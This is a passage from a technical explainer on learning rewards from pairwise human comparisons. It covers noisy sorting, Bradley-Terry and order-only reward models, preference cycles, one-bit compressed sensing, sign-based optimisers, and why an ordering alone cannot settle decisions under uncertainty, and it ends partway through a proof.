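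Braverman and Mossel add up such probabilities over the possible wrong rankings to prove that the average item almost certainly ends up within a constant number of places of its true position, however long the list is. For a list of n items, the worst-placed item is off by a number of places proportional to log n, so going from a thousand items to a million roughly doubles the worst error. The method needs a number of comparisons proportional to n × log n, which for a thousand items is about 10,000 multiplied by a constant that depends on the flip rate. The errors don't have to be independent, but each judgment must have a better-than-even chance of being right whatever the other judgments were. An annotator who always favours long answers would break this condition.

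If annotators can judge the same pair repeatedly, a developer can recover the exact order. The simplest way is to run an ordinary sorting algorithm, ask each question about log n times and take the majority answer, which needs on the order of n × (log n)² comparisons. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) describes methods that need fewer comparisons, approaching the number needed for ordinary sorting as the flip rate falls to zero.

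These algorithms choose which pairs to ask about. For N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs from n items instead, *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) guarantees that the worst-placed item is off by at most a constant times (n²/N) × log n × log log n positions. Doubling the number of comparisons halves this limit, but lowering it to roughly log n takes nearly as many comparisons as there are pairs. Preference datasets are far smaller than that, so reward models have to rely on features that answers share.

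### Scores that keep only the order

Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if its scores put the answers in the right order, and they propose a simpler method designed only to achieve this. They label every winning answer 1 and every losing answer 0, discard the information about which answers were paired, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single answer. They use the classifier's log odds as the score.

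If the pairs are chosen at random, a better answer wins more often, so the classifier's scores put the answers in the right order. The order may be wrong if the pairs are chosen another way. Suppose the blunt reply to the panicking presenter was compared only with the advice to call in sick, while the warm reply was compared only with an even better one. The classifier would score the blunt reply higher because it won more often. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of the competing answer.

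Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning, and prompts from two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with errors concentrated on close pairs. The trained reward models then had to pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, and the existing reward model scored their picks.

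The classifiers did better overall. With 40,000 comparisons and error rates between 5% and 38%, their performance fell less than that of the Bradley-Terry models as errors became more common, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. In tests that varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifiers did better throughout. This is good evidence that a reward model can pick good answers without estimating the odds of each comparison correctly. But picking the best of 500 answers uses only the order of their scores, so the experiment could not have detected any harm from wrong gaps between scores.

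The researchers also had the simulated annotator compare answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models further. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so comparing them is error-prone. If utilities follow a bell curve, making them a little over three times as spread out would raise an annotator's accuracy from 67% to 84%. Comparisons across prompts helped most where answers to the same prompt were most alike.

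### When no set of scores fits

A model fitted to comparisons can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where A is better than B and B is better than C. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If annotators judge each pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, the average of 40% and 88%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first. A classifier trained on wins and losses would make the same mistake. The ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments would be correct.

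Xing's explanation is that annotators have limited attention. The difference between B and C might be easy to see, perhaps because they share a format, while A's advantages take effort to check. No set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the developer collected. If most comparisons were between A and B, the same opinions would put A first.

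If scores explained the votes, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero. In the example they add up to 2. Xing tested this on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, and found larger departures from zero than chance would produce.

Sometimes the majorities form a cycle. If three equal groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three rankings then tie for contradicting the fewest comparisons. AI models also choose in cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model, gpt-oss-20b, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive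 rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Random noise around one fixed ordering could produce occasional cycles. But if a model's choices came from fixed scores plus independent noise, and it usually chose A over B and B over C, then it would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. For nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than such noise could explain. Changes in the prompt's wording or the order of the options did not account for them. A mixture of several orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did, even for some factual questions.

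In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model instead of scoring each answer separately. The model takes two answers and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if policies can choose among answers at random. For the two-to-one cycle, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

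Their example shows how this differs from maximising a reward. Three groups each have one strong preference, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same answer, and a slight change in the groups' sizes makes it switch to another. The difference is smaller in practice, because the three rewards are almost equal and the usual penalty would keep the policy close to its starting point.

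To train a language model this way, Munos and colleagues have the policy and an opponent answer the same prompt, and use the predicted probability that the policy's answer wins as the reward. In their main method, the opponent is a blend of the current and starting policies. On a summarisation task judged by a larger language model, the result depended heavily on the blend. The trained model beat an RLHF model 60% of the time when the starting policy had a weight of 12.5%, but only 28% of the time when the weight was 75%. The researchers don't claim that their method is better than RLHF, because the two used different learned preference models.

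A Nash policy can handle cyclic preferences, but its objective measures how often responses win, not how much better they are. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, this objective would favour the model with better style on two prompts over the model that avoids a critical medical error on the third.

### Gaps from inconsistent choices

The standard way to learn the size of a gap relies on people's inconsistency. Suppose the warm, blunt and call-in-sick replies have utilities of 2, 1 and −2. If everyone always picks the better reply, warm beats blunt and blunt beats call-in-sick 100% of the time, so gaps of any size would fit. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the win rates are 73% and 95%, which correspond to gaps of 1 and 3. We can then infer that the second gap is three times the first.

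Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that, for tasks with many steps, unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise contain strictly more information about the reward than unlimited comparisons without errors. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For instance, the win rates of 73% and 95% imply gaps with a ratio of 3 under the Bradley-Terry model but 2.7 under Thurstone's.

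The fitted gaps also depend on how careful the annotators are. If annotators with the same values were twice as sensitive to differences, the win rates would rise to 88% and 99.8%, and the fitted gaps would double to 2 and 6. The ratio of the gaps would still be right, but only because the annotators were equally careful with both pairs.

In practice some differences are much easier to see than others. Xing describes this with a formula:

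log odds of choosing A over B = default tendency + attention × utility difference

The default tendency includes effects such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Suppose it is zero and A wins 52% of the time, a log odds of 0.08. The answers might differ in utility by 0.08 and have the annotators' full attention (a value of 1), or they might differ by 8 and have an attention of only 0.01. Both cases produce the same win rate, so collecting more labels of the same kind would never distinguish them. Xing points out that the second case matters more for safety, because it includes answers that read well but are subtly misleading.

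The opposite happens in Whitfill and Slocum's example, where correcting an obvious spelling mistake wins about as often as correcting dangerous medical advice. In Xing's terms, the spelling mistake gets enough attention to make a tiny gap look large. If the medical error were subtle, the Bradley-Terry model could even assign the spelling correction the larger gap. Win rates measure how reliably people notice that one answer is better, so they are a poor guide to how much people care about the difference.

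Even with perfectly uniform attention, large gaps in utility are hard to measure. The better answer wins 98.2% of the time with a gap of 4 and 99.8% of the time with a gap of 6. The probability that it wins all of 100 judgments is 16% in the first case and 78% in the second, so an unbroken run of wins could come from either gap. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in utility.

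Annotators usually judge each pair of answers only once, so a reward model has to estimate the pair's win rate from other pairs that it treats as similar. Its estimate of the size of a preference therefore depends on what answers have in common.

### Weights from trade-offs

Suppose that people value answers to a travel question by adding up two features: the number of useful tips and the number of warnings about real dangers. Write (3, 0) for an answer with three tips and no warnings. An annotator who never makes mistakes prefers (3, 0) to (0, 1), and (0, 1) to (2, 0). If a tip is worth w₁ and a warning w₂, the choices mean that:

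3w₁ > w₂ and w₂ > 2w₁

A warning is therefore worth between two and three tips. The two choices reveal something about size even though the annotator only picked winners and was perfectly consistent. Asking the annotator to compare (5, 0) with (0, 2) would show whether a warning is worth more or less than 2.5 tips. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten more would narrow it to less than a thousandth of a tip.

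This works only if the comparisons involve trade-offs. If (3, 1) beats (2, 0), the winner has more of everything, so the result doesn't help determine the ratio. The same method could answer the objection about spelling. A developer could show annotators an accurate medical answer with twenty spelling mistakes next to a dangerous one with none. If the accurate answer wins, avoiding the danger matters more than avoiding twenty spelling mistakes.

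Engineers call the general problem one-bit compressed sensing. They try to recover a list of unknown numbers from measurements that each give only the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers. For preferences, the unknown numbers are the weights that people give to each feature. Each measurement multiplies the differences in features between two answers by these weights and adds the results. The sign of the sum shows which answer wins.

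The weights form a vector whose direction gives the ratios between them and whose length gives their overall size. Knowing only which option is preferred in each pair can reveal the direction but not the length, because doubling every weight leaves every preference the same. The direction is still cardinal information, since it fixes the relative sizes of all the gaps in value between options. For a policy trained under a penalty, the missing length acts like an unknown multiplier on the optimisation pressure β, which the developer can adjust.

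*One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) proves that a practical algorithm can recover the direction to any desired accuracy. If only s of n features matter, the number of signs it needs grows in proportion to s × (log(n/s))², so adding many irrelevant features only slightly increases that number. The proof assumes random measurements that follow a bell curve. Features that take only two values can make recovery impossible. If every measurement multiplies each weight by +1 or −1, weights of (1, 0) and (1, ½) always give the same signs. The second weight is too small to change the sign, so no amount of data would be enough to tell whether the second feature matters.

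Real annotators make mistakes, and nobody knows their link function. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) shows that the direction of the weights can be recovered despite both problems. In its simplest form, the method subtracts each loser's features from the winner's and averages the results over all comparisons. If the feature differences follow independent bell curves of equal width, this average points in the same direction as the weights. The method works for almost any link function, including the Bradley-Terry one. It also works when the flip rate is close to one half, although it then needs more data.

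So a developer can learn relative weights without assuming that the Bradley-Terry curve is correct, an assumption the method based on win rates needs. The theorem still requires the chance of each choice to depend only on the weighted sum. If annotators overlook a subtle feature half the time, its estimated weight will be too small, just as a gap in utility looks too small when people fail to notice it.

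*Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) explains that the signs of measurements alone contain no information about a signal's length, but that adding random noise to each measurement before taking its sign makes the length recoverable. Comparing each measurement with a known threshold instead of zero also works, according to *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016). The first technique resembles Thurstone's model, with each annotator's random bias acting as the added noise. But unlike engineers, who know how much noise they added, a developer has to guess how noisy the annotators are.

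The weakest point in applying these results to language models is the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of known features. In the travel advice example, a third tip may be worth much less than the first. The two choices would then still show that a warning is worth more than two tips together and less than three, but not that it is worth at least twice as much as the first tip. A reward model's final layer does compute a weighted sum, but the network learns the features during training. If the network can stretch or squeeze its scores without changing their order, error-free comparisons can't determine which scores are right. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues find that when rewards add up over many steps, error-free comparisons may determine the rewards up to a common scale or little more than their order, depending on the task.

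Comparisons between gambles need no assumption about features. An annotator could choose between the blunt reply for certain and a gamble that gives the warm reply with some probability and the advice to call in sick otherwise. If the warm reply has a utility of 2, the blunt reply 1 and the advice to call in sick −2, the annotator should prefer the blunt reply when the chance of the warm one is 70%, and the gamble when it is 80%. These two choices place the blunt reply between 70% and 80% of the way from the worst reply to the best. Skalse and colleagues build on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that enough choices of this kind determine a person's utilities up to a common scale and an added constant, provided that the person maximises average utility. Ordinary preference data, however, contain only choices between single answers.

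## Optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient

Gradient descent trains a network by estimating how steeply the training loss rises or falls as each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) changes. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and further where the slope is steeper.

signSGD keeps the direction and drops the steepness, so every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SIGNSGD*, studied it as a way to train one network on many machines, because a sign takes one bit to send and an ordinary gradient entry takes 32. On a large image-recognition task, a version that takes the sign of a running average of gradients did about as well as Adam, a very widely used optimiser, and about 2% worse than well-tuned gradient descent. Adam is itself a close relative of signSGD, and sign-based methods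 are now serious options for language models: *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that two of them match Adam at moderate scale with large batches, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that they beat its standard variant in pretraining.

These optimisers ignore the size of each gradient component and still train good models. That looks like evidence that the direction of a preference is enough, so it is important to understand exactly when and why they work.

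### How much one step helps

Training estimates each slope from a random sample of the data, so the estimate can have the wrong sign. Let g be the true slope for one parameter, ρ the chance that the estimate has the right sign, and δ the step size. If the sign is right, the step lowers the loss by about δ × |g|. If it is wrong, the step raises the loss by the same amount. The average improvement is therefore:

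ρ × δ|g| − (1 − ρ) × δ|g| = δ × |g| × (2ρ − 1)

The factor 2ρ − 1 is the same one that shrinks the signal when annotators flip labels at random, with ρ in place of 1 − η.

This treats the loss as a straight line, but real losses curve. A loss is smooth if its slopes can't change faster than some fixed rate, L for each parameter. Curvature then costs at most Lδ²/2 per parameter, whichever way the parameter moves. Adding up over all parameters gives the bound that Safaryan and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods*, use:

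expected fall in loss ≥ δ × Σ |gᵢ|(2ρᵢ − 1) − (δ²/2) × Σ Lᵢ

For a single parameter with a slope of 2, a 60% chance of the right sign, L = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.005, so the loss falls by at least 0.035 on average. If that chance were 50%, the first term would be zero and the bound would no longer guarantee an average decrease.

Given a small enough step, signSGD makes progress if every sign is right more than half the time, even if the estimated sizes are far off, including on average. A few parameters whose signs are usually wrong don't necessarily stop the loss from falling, because the other parameters may lower it by more than these raise it. But those few drift the wrong way, and as the slopes for the other parameters flatten out, the drift starts to raise the loss by more than the others lower it.

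The second term explains why signSGD with a fixed step never quite reaches the optimum. Near the optimum the slopes shrink, but the curvature term stays the same. In the example, once the slope has fallen to 0.2, the first term is 0.004, too small to offset the curvature term of 0.005. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with no noise. The loss is x² + y², and both parameters start half a step above zero. Every sign is correct, so the first step takes both to half a step below zero, the next takes them back, and they alternate between the two points for ever. Ordinary gradient descent would settle, because its steps shrink with the slope.

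A developer can fix this by shrinking the step on a schedule, which needs no information about slopes. Li and colleagues instead multiply the step by the total size of the gradient. This reaches the optimum much faster on well-behaved losses, but it restores some of the information that signSGD discards.

### When the signs cancel

Safaryan and Richtárik require ρ to exceed one half for every parameter whose true slope isn't zero, at every point that training might reach. They illustrate what happens when this condition fails with a problem that Karimireddy and colleagues devised. It has two parameters, two training examples and an optimum at (0, 0).

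In one version of the problem, the gradient at the point (1, 1) is (3, −1) on the first example and (−1, 3) on the second. The average is (1, 1), so both parameters should go down. But signSGD uses only the signs of the gradient on one example at a time, which are either (+, −) or (−, +). Each step lowers one parameter and raises the other by the same amount, so each sign is right exactly half the time and the parameters' sum stays at 2 however long training runs. Ordinary gradient descent does better because it also uses the sizes of the gradients, so on average the 3 outweighs the −1 and both parameters go down.

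Safaryan and Richtárik also ran signSGD with a fixed step on a standard test problem with ten parameters. With one sample per step, many signs were wrong more than half the time and training diverged. With two samples it oscillated, and with five or eight it improved steadily as the signs became more reliable.

### Majority votes between machines

When several machines train one network, each can send the signs of its gradient to a central server, which takes a majority vote for every parameter and sends the result back. Voting reduces independent errors, as it does among annotators, provided each machine's signs are correct more than half the time.

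Bernstein and colleagues prove that voting between M machines reduces the effect of noise by a factor of √M, the same as averaging their full gradients. The proof assumes that the noise in each slope is symmetric around the true value and has a single peak, which makes the sign more likely to be right than wrong, however weak the signal. The assumption is often reasonable, because each machine averages over a batch of examples before taking the sign, and averages of many samples tend towards a symmetric bell curve. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports that the noise was close to symmetric in the gradients of an image classifier, measured with batches of 128.

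Voting also limits the damage a faulty machine can do. In the second paper, three out of seven machines sent the opposite of every sign they computed, and the network still learned, although it needed a smaller step size to keep training stable. The paper's theorem covers any share of such machines below one half. Because these machines reverse their own noisy estimates, they sometimes vote correctly by accident. A machine that always sends the opposite of the true sign does more damage. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) proves that voting then tolerates a share of less than 1 − 1/(2ρ), where ρ is the probability that an honest machine is right. If ρ is 60%, the limit is only about 17%. Annotators who share a systematic error resemble this second kind of machine on the pairs that error affects, since they are wrong every time and in the same direction.

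Symmetry matters because most samples from a skewed distribution can have the opposite sign to the average, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' example with one adjustable number. In a variant of an example from Bernstein and colleagues, an estimated slope is −1 nine times in ten and +20 one time in ten. The true slope is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1, but 90% of the signs are negative. Voting makes this worse. One machine gets the sign right 10% of the time, a majority vote of three machines 2.8%, and a majority vote of eleven 0.03%.

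Averaging before taking the sign fixes the problem, because the rare large value then counts at its full size instead of as one vote in ten. In a batch of 20 samples, a single +20 outweighs nineteen −1s, so the average has the right sign whenever the batch contains at least one +20, which happens 88% of the time. With 100 samples, the sign is right 98% of the time. A batch of seven is enough to make it right more than half the time, and from that size on, voting between machines helps again.

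Ignoring the gradient's size also helps with the occasional enormous gradient estimates in language-model training, any one of which can disrupt ordinary gradient descent. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues, 2025) proves that signSGD copes with such noise without the careful tuning that other remedies need. However, its guarantee for noise of any shape applies to a version that averages each batch before taking the sign, and its guarantee for voting again assumes symmetric noise. Voting also gives a rare but important example the same small weight as a freak measurement.

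Batches don't help if the machines have different data and one machine's data should count for more. Safaryan and Richtárik point out that multiplying one machine's loss by any positive number leaves all the signs the same but can move the overall optimum anywhere between the machines' own optima or beyond. The server can't detect this change, just as a vote doesn't record how strongly each person feels.

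### A gradient's sign and a person's choice

The sign of a gradient entry shows which way to move one parameter to lower a given loss, while the sign of a comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers. In RLHF and DPO, the comparisons help define the loss, which the optimiser then tries to minimise. Replacing Adam with signSGD changes the optimiser's path and speed but not the minimum of the loss. If the comparisons have put that minimum in the wrong place, the optimiser will still go there even if it has the correct sign for every gradient entry.

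The sign of a gradient also depends on the sizes of the effects on individual examples, because training adds these effects up before the optimiser takes the sign. If a parameter moves the policy from the safer model in Whitfill and Slocum's example towards the more stylish one, the slope of total utility along it is 0.4 for better style minus 100 for the medical error. The slope is negative, yet prompt-by-prompt comparisons favour the change by two to one. The success of signSGD therefore doesn't show that comparisons contain enough information about what people value.

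The mathematics does carry over to a method in which comparisons directly determine the direction of each step. In that method, ρ is the probability that a judgment favours the policy with the higher average utility.

### Taking steps directly from comparisons

Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, propose such a method. It needs no reward model and no assumption that choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Each round goes as follows:

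1. Draw a random direction, with one random number for each of the policy's parameters, and make a second policy by moving the parameters a short distance that way.
2. Have both policies produce N batches of behaviour, each containing D complete runs. For a language model, a run would be an answer.
3. Show a judge the batches in pairs, one from each policy, and ask which has the better average.
4. Take a majority vote over the N judgments.
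5. If the second policy wins, move the original parameters a step in the random direction. Otherwise, move them a step in the opposite direction.

Unlike signSGD, this method uses one sign per round for the whole network, which shows only whether a random direction leads uphill or downhill. Averaged over many random directions, the steps still point along the true gradient, for the same reason that averaging the differences between winners and losers recovers the direction of the weights in one-bit compressed sensing.

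The judge may use any link function that is smooth, increasing and symmetric, and steeper than zero for close calls. Zhang and Ying prove that the remaining slope of average utility, at a point picked from the training run, is at most about:

√d × [ √(H/T) + 1/(√s × N^¼) + √ε ]

Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a run, T the number of rounds, and s the slope of the link function at zero, which is 1/4 for Bradley-Terry. The first term is the usual one for searching in random directions, and four times as many rounds halve it. The second comes from taking a vote among a limited number of judgments, and halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. In the third, ε is the gap in average utility below which comparisons of batches may favour the wrong policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, ε shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, so making the batches 16 times as large halves this term.

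Training is guaranteed only to get close to a policy that small changes barely improve, which may not be the best policy overall. This guarantee depends on choosing the right distance between the two policies in step 1. If they are too close, the judge can't tell them apart, and if they are too far apart, a win no longer shows which way the slope runs at the starting point.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with programs as judges. The judges' choices followed either the Bradley-Terry curve or a straight line. ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers, also tries random directions but uses the Bradley-Terry formula to work out how much better one run is than another. The table gives final scores averaged over 50 repeats.

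| Method | Cheetah, Bradley-Terry | Cheetah, straight line | Hopper, Bradley-Terry | Hopper, straight line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Estimating sizes seemed to help slightly when the assumed link function was correct and to hurt when it was wrong. Only one of the four differences between Sign-SZPO and ZPG, the one for the cheetah with straight-line judges, is larger than the margins of error. The low scores in the last two rows are weak evidence about language models, because these networks had only about 6,000 parameters. The √d in the guarantee would make it much weaker for a model with billions of parameters, although Zhang and Ying argue that fine-tuning often depends on far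 fewer dimensions.

### Rare disasters and batch size

The robots learned from batches of one run each. Zhang and Ying explain that this was enough because the simulations were almost deterministic, so one run was a good guide to a policy's average. They also give an example where one run is a poor guide. One policy always earns 1, while the other earns 2 in 10% of runs, 5 in 18% and nothing in the remaining 72%, for an average of 1.1. The second policy is better on average, but a judge who always picks the higher-scoring run will choose it only 28% of the time.

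Rare disasters have the opposite effect and make a bad policy look good. Suppose the current policy's answers always have a utility of 1. A modified policy gives answers worth 1.1, except that one in a hundred is a disaster worth −100. Its average utility is about 0.09, so the change is a serious mistake. Yet a judge who compares one answer from each policy and always recognises the better one will prefer the modified policy 99% of the time. As with the skewed gradients, collecting more judgments makes the majority more likely to favour the wrong policy.

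Larger batches help because a disaster lowers the average of the whole batch. With 10 answers per batch, 90% of the modified policy's batches contain no disaster, and it wins all of those comparisons. At about 69 answers per batch, each policy wins half the time, and at 300 the original policy wins 95% of the time. The batch size has to grow in proportion to how rare the disaster is. If it happened once in a million answers, and were bad enough to outweigh the other gains, the original policy would need batches of about 690,000 answers to win half the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be unable to judge the average of a large batch accurately.

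Single answers would be enough for one kind of judge, whose chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the utility gap. The average vote then reflects the average gap, whatever the distribution. In the example, such a judge, if certain to reject a disaster, would prefer an answer worth 1.1 to one worth 1 only 50.05% of the time. The modified policy would lose overall, but so narrowly that it would take about 49,000 judgments to put the result two standard errors from a tie. The judges would also have to choose almost at random between ordinary answers, whereas people who can see a small improvement usually pick it far more often than 50.05% of the time.

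## Decisions that an ordering cannot settle

Suppose that annotators never make mistakes, comparisons cost nothing, and the resulting reward model ranks all the answers to every prompt correctly. Its scores can still be wrong about how much better one answer is than another. Those errors matter for some uses of the scores, so Sun and colleagues are only partly right that a developer can optimise against the scores however large the errors are.

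### Scale and shape

A reward model that gets the order right can still get the scale wrong, by multiplying every gap between rewards by the same factor. It can also get the shape wrong, by changing the relative sizes of the gaps.

Suppose the starting policy gives three answers equally often, and their utilities are 0, 1 and 2. If the optimisation pressure β is 1, the best policy under the usual penalty gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Scores of 0, 2 and 4 have the right shape but twice the right scale. The best policy depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so halving β cancels the error.

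If the best answer were worth 10 instead of 2, the order would be the same, but the best policy would give that answer more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who knows only the order can't tell which of these policies to aim for. Raising β to 9 would make scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce nearly the right policy on this prompt. But β applies to every prompt, so this would also exaggerate gaps ninefold where the scores were already correct.

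Sometimes no value of β works even for a single prompt. Suppose three answers have utilities 0, 9 and 10, so one is a disaster and the other two are almost equally good. With β = 1, the best policy gives the disaster 0.003% of the time and the other two 27% and 73%. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 preserve this order but would produce the disaster 9% of the time. Raising β to about 5.2 would make the disaster as rare as it should be, but the middle answer would then appear less than 1% of the time instead of 27%.

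Whitfill and Slocum prove that two rewards rank all possible models the same way exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. The multiplier must be the same for every prompt. A reward model that doubles the gaps between responses on medical questions and gets all other questions right will therefore rank some possible models wrongly, even though its only error on any one prompt is one of scale.

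Developers sometimes change the shape of the reward function on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Bradley-Terry rewards treat an improvement the same whether the answer was poor or already good. It replaces a reward r with log(1 / (1 + e^(−r))), which flattens out for high rewards. Suppose three answers are equally likely before training and have rewards of −4, 0 and 4. A model trained on the original rewards with β = 1 gives the best answer 98% of the time. Trained on the transformed rewards, it gives the best answer 65% of the time and the middle answer 33%, although the order hasn't changed. The result also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons can't reveal.

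### Where order is enough

A policy needs only the order of the answers if it can answer every prompt separately and is not penalized for changing. A system that returns the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) also needs only the order. With three equally likely answers and N = 4, it returns the best one 80% of the time, whether that answer is worth 2 or 10.

*BOND* (2024) shows that best-of-N gives the same policy as training under a penalty with a particular reward, the logarithm of the share of the starting policy's answers that a given answer beats. If there are no ties:

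new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × (share of answers it beats)^(N − 1)

With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others gets eight times the boost of one that beats 45%. So best-of-N has a shape too, but it comes from how common better and worse answers are, and people's values affect only the order. Training methods can share this property. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-N, and *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its rank among the starting policy's answers. Stretching or squeezing the reward model's scores then has no effect. This protects training when the reward model's shape is wrong, but it also discards the shape when it is right. If the worst 1% of answers are dangerous, they occupy only the bottom hundredth of the rank scale, directly below the harmless ones.

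The order also doesn't settle how many answers to generate. In the three-answer example, generating eight answers instead of four raises average utility by 0.17 if the best answer is worth 2, and by 1.44 if it is worth 10. Whether to double the computation depends on the size of that gain.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method resembles GRPO, but it replaces each answer's advantage with a number based only on its rank in the group. The best answer gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as summarisation and chat, with eight answers per prompt. The rank-based method earned higher rewards than GRPO throughout training. In summarisation with the largest model, it reached GRPO's final reward on validation prompts by step 100. An AI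 judge preferred the policy from that step to the final GRPO policy 52% of the time.

This is good evidence that ranks can be a better training signal than the unreliable gaps between a reward model's scores. Part of the speed may come from larger advantages, though. With eight answers, the typical rank-based advantage is about 31% larger than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues note that their policies move away from the starting policy faster. Win rates also don't measure how serious the few losses were. In a group with one dangerous answer and seven good ones of almost equal quality, GRPO gives the dangerous answer an advantage of −2.6 and the others about +0.4 each. The rank-based method gives the dangerous answer −2 and the lowest-ranked good answer −1.4, so it discourages that good answer about 70% as strongly as the dangerous one.

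### Choices under uncertainty

An AI agent might be booking a user's travel to a meeting. The user would most like to arrive the evening before, would accept arriving just in time, and would hate to miss the meeting. One itinerary gets the user there just in time. Another has a tight connection, with equal chances of arriving the evening before and of missing the meeting.

Suppose missing the meeting has a utility of 0 and arriving the evening before has a utility of 1. The risky itinerary has an even chance of each, so it is worth 0.5 on average. If arriving just in time is worth 0.4, the agent should take the risk. If it is worth 0.6, the agent should book the safe itinerary. The user ranks the three results in the same order in both cases, so further comparisons between them can't settle the choice. If arriving just in time were worth 0.99, taking the risk would lose almost half of the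 available utility on average.

Averaging scores gives arbitrary results when the scores convey only an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of 2 or 4 with an even chance of 0 or 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps all four numbers in the same order but raises the second average to 5. Skalse and colleagues, who studied what different kinds of data reveal about a reward, reach the same conclusion for tasks with many steps. Most of the data sources they consider contain enough information to find the best policy for a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons don't when outcomes depend on chance.

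This is why John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an idea Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926, based utility on choices between gambles. If the traveller is indifferent between arriving just in time and a gamble with a 60% chance of arriving the evening before and a 40% chance of missing the meeting, then arriving just in time has a utility of 0.6.

That number is enough to evaluate any other itinerary. Suppose one offers a 30% chance of arriving the evening before, a 50% chance of arriving just in time and a 20% chance of missing the meeting. We can replace arriving just in time with the gamble that the traveller finds equally good, which has a 60% chance of the best result. Half of 60% is 30%, and adding the original 30% makes the itinerary as good as a 60% chance of the best result and a 40% chance of the worst. Every itinerary reduces to a single chance of the best result in this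 way, and the traveller should choose the one with the highest chance.

The argument relies on four axioms. The traveller can compare any two gambles (completeness), and the preferences contain no cycles (transitivity). Some mixture of the best and worst results is as good as the middle one (continuity). Replacing part of a gamble with something equally good doesn't change the gamble's value (independence). People sometimes violate independence in experiments, so the utilities a developer infers may depend on which gambles the annotators see.

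Annotators could instead compare whole itineraries, taking the odds of a delay into account. Their comparisons would settle this booking, but might not settle the next one if delays have become more common. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can match the true one perfectly on average under one set of odds and be arbitrarily wrong when the odds change.

### Trade-offs between prompts

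A language model is a kind of gamble, because nobody knows which prompt will come next. Whitfill and Slocum use this parallel to prove that if a developer's preferences satisfy the four axioms, the developer prefers the model with the highest sum of average utilities, one for each prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt show whether a change raises or lowers one term of this sum, but not by how much.

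Their proof that such comparisons can't always identify the best model takes four steps:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers the first model overall, and the other prefers the second.
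3. Both developers would label every comparison identically, so they would produce the same dataset.
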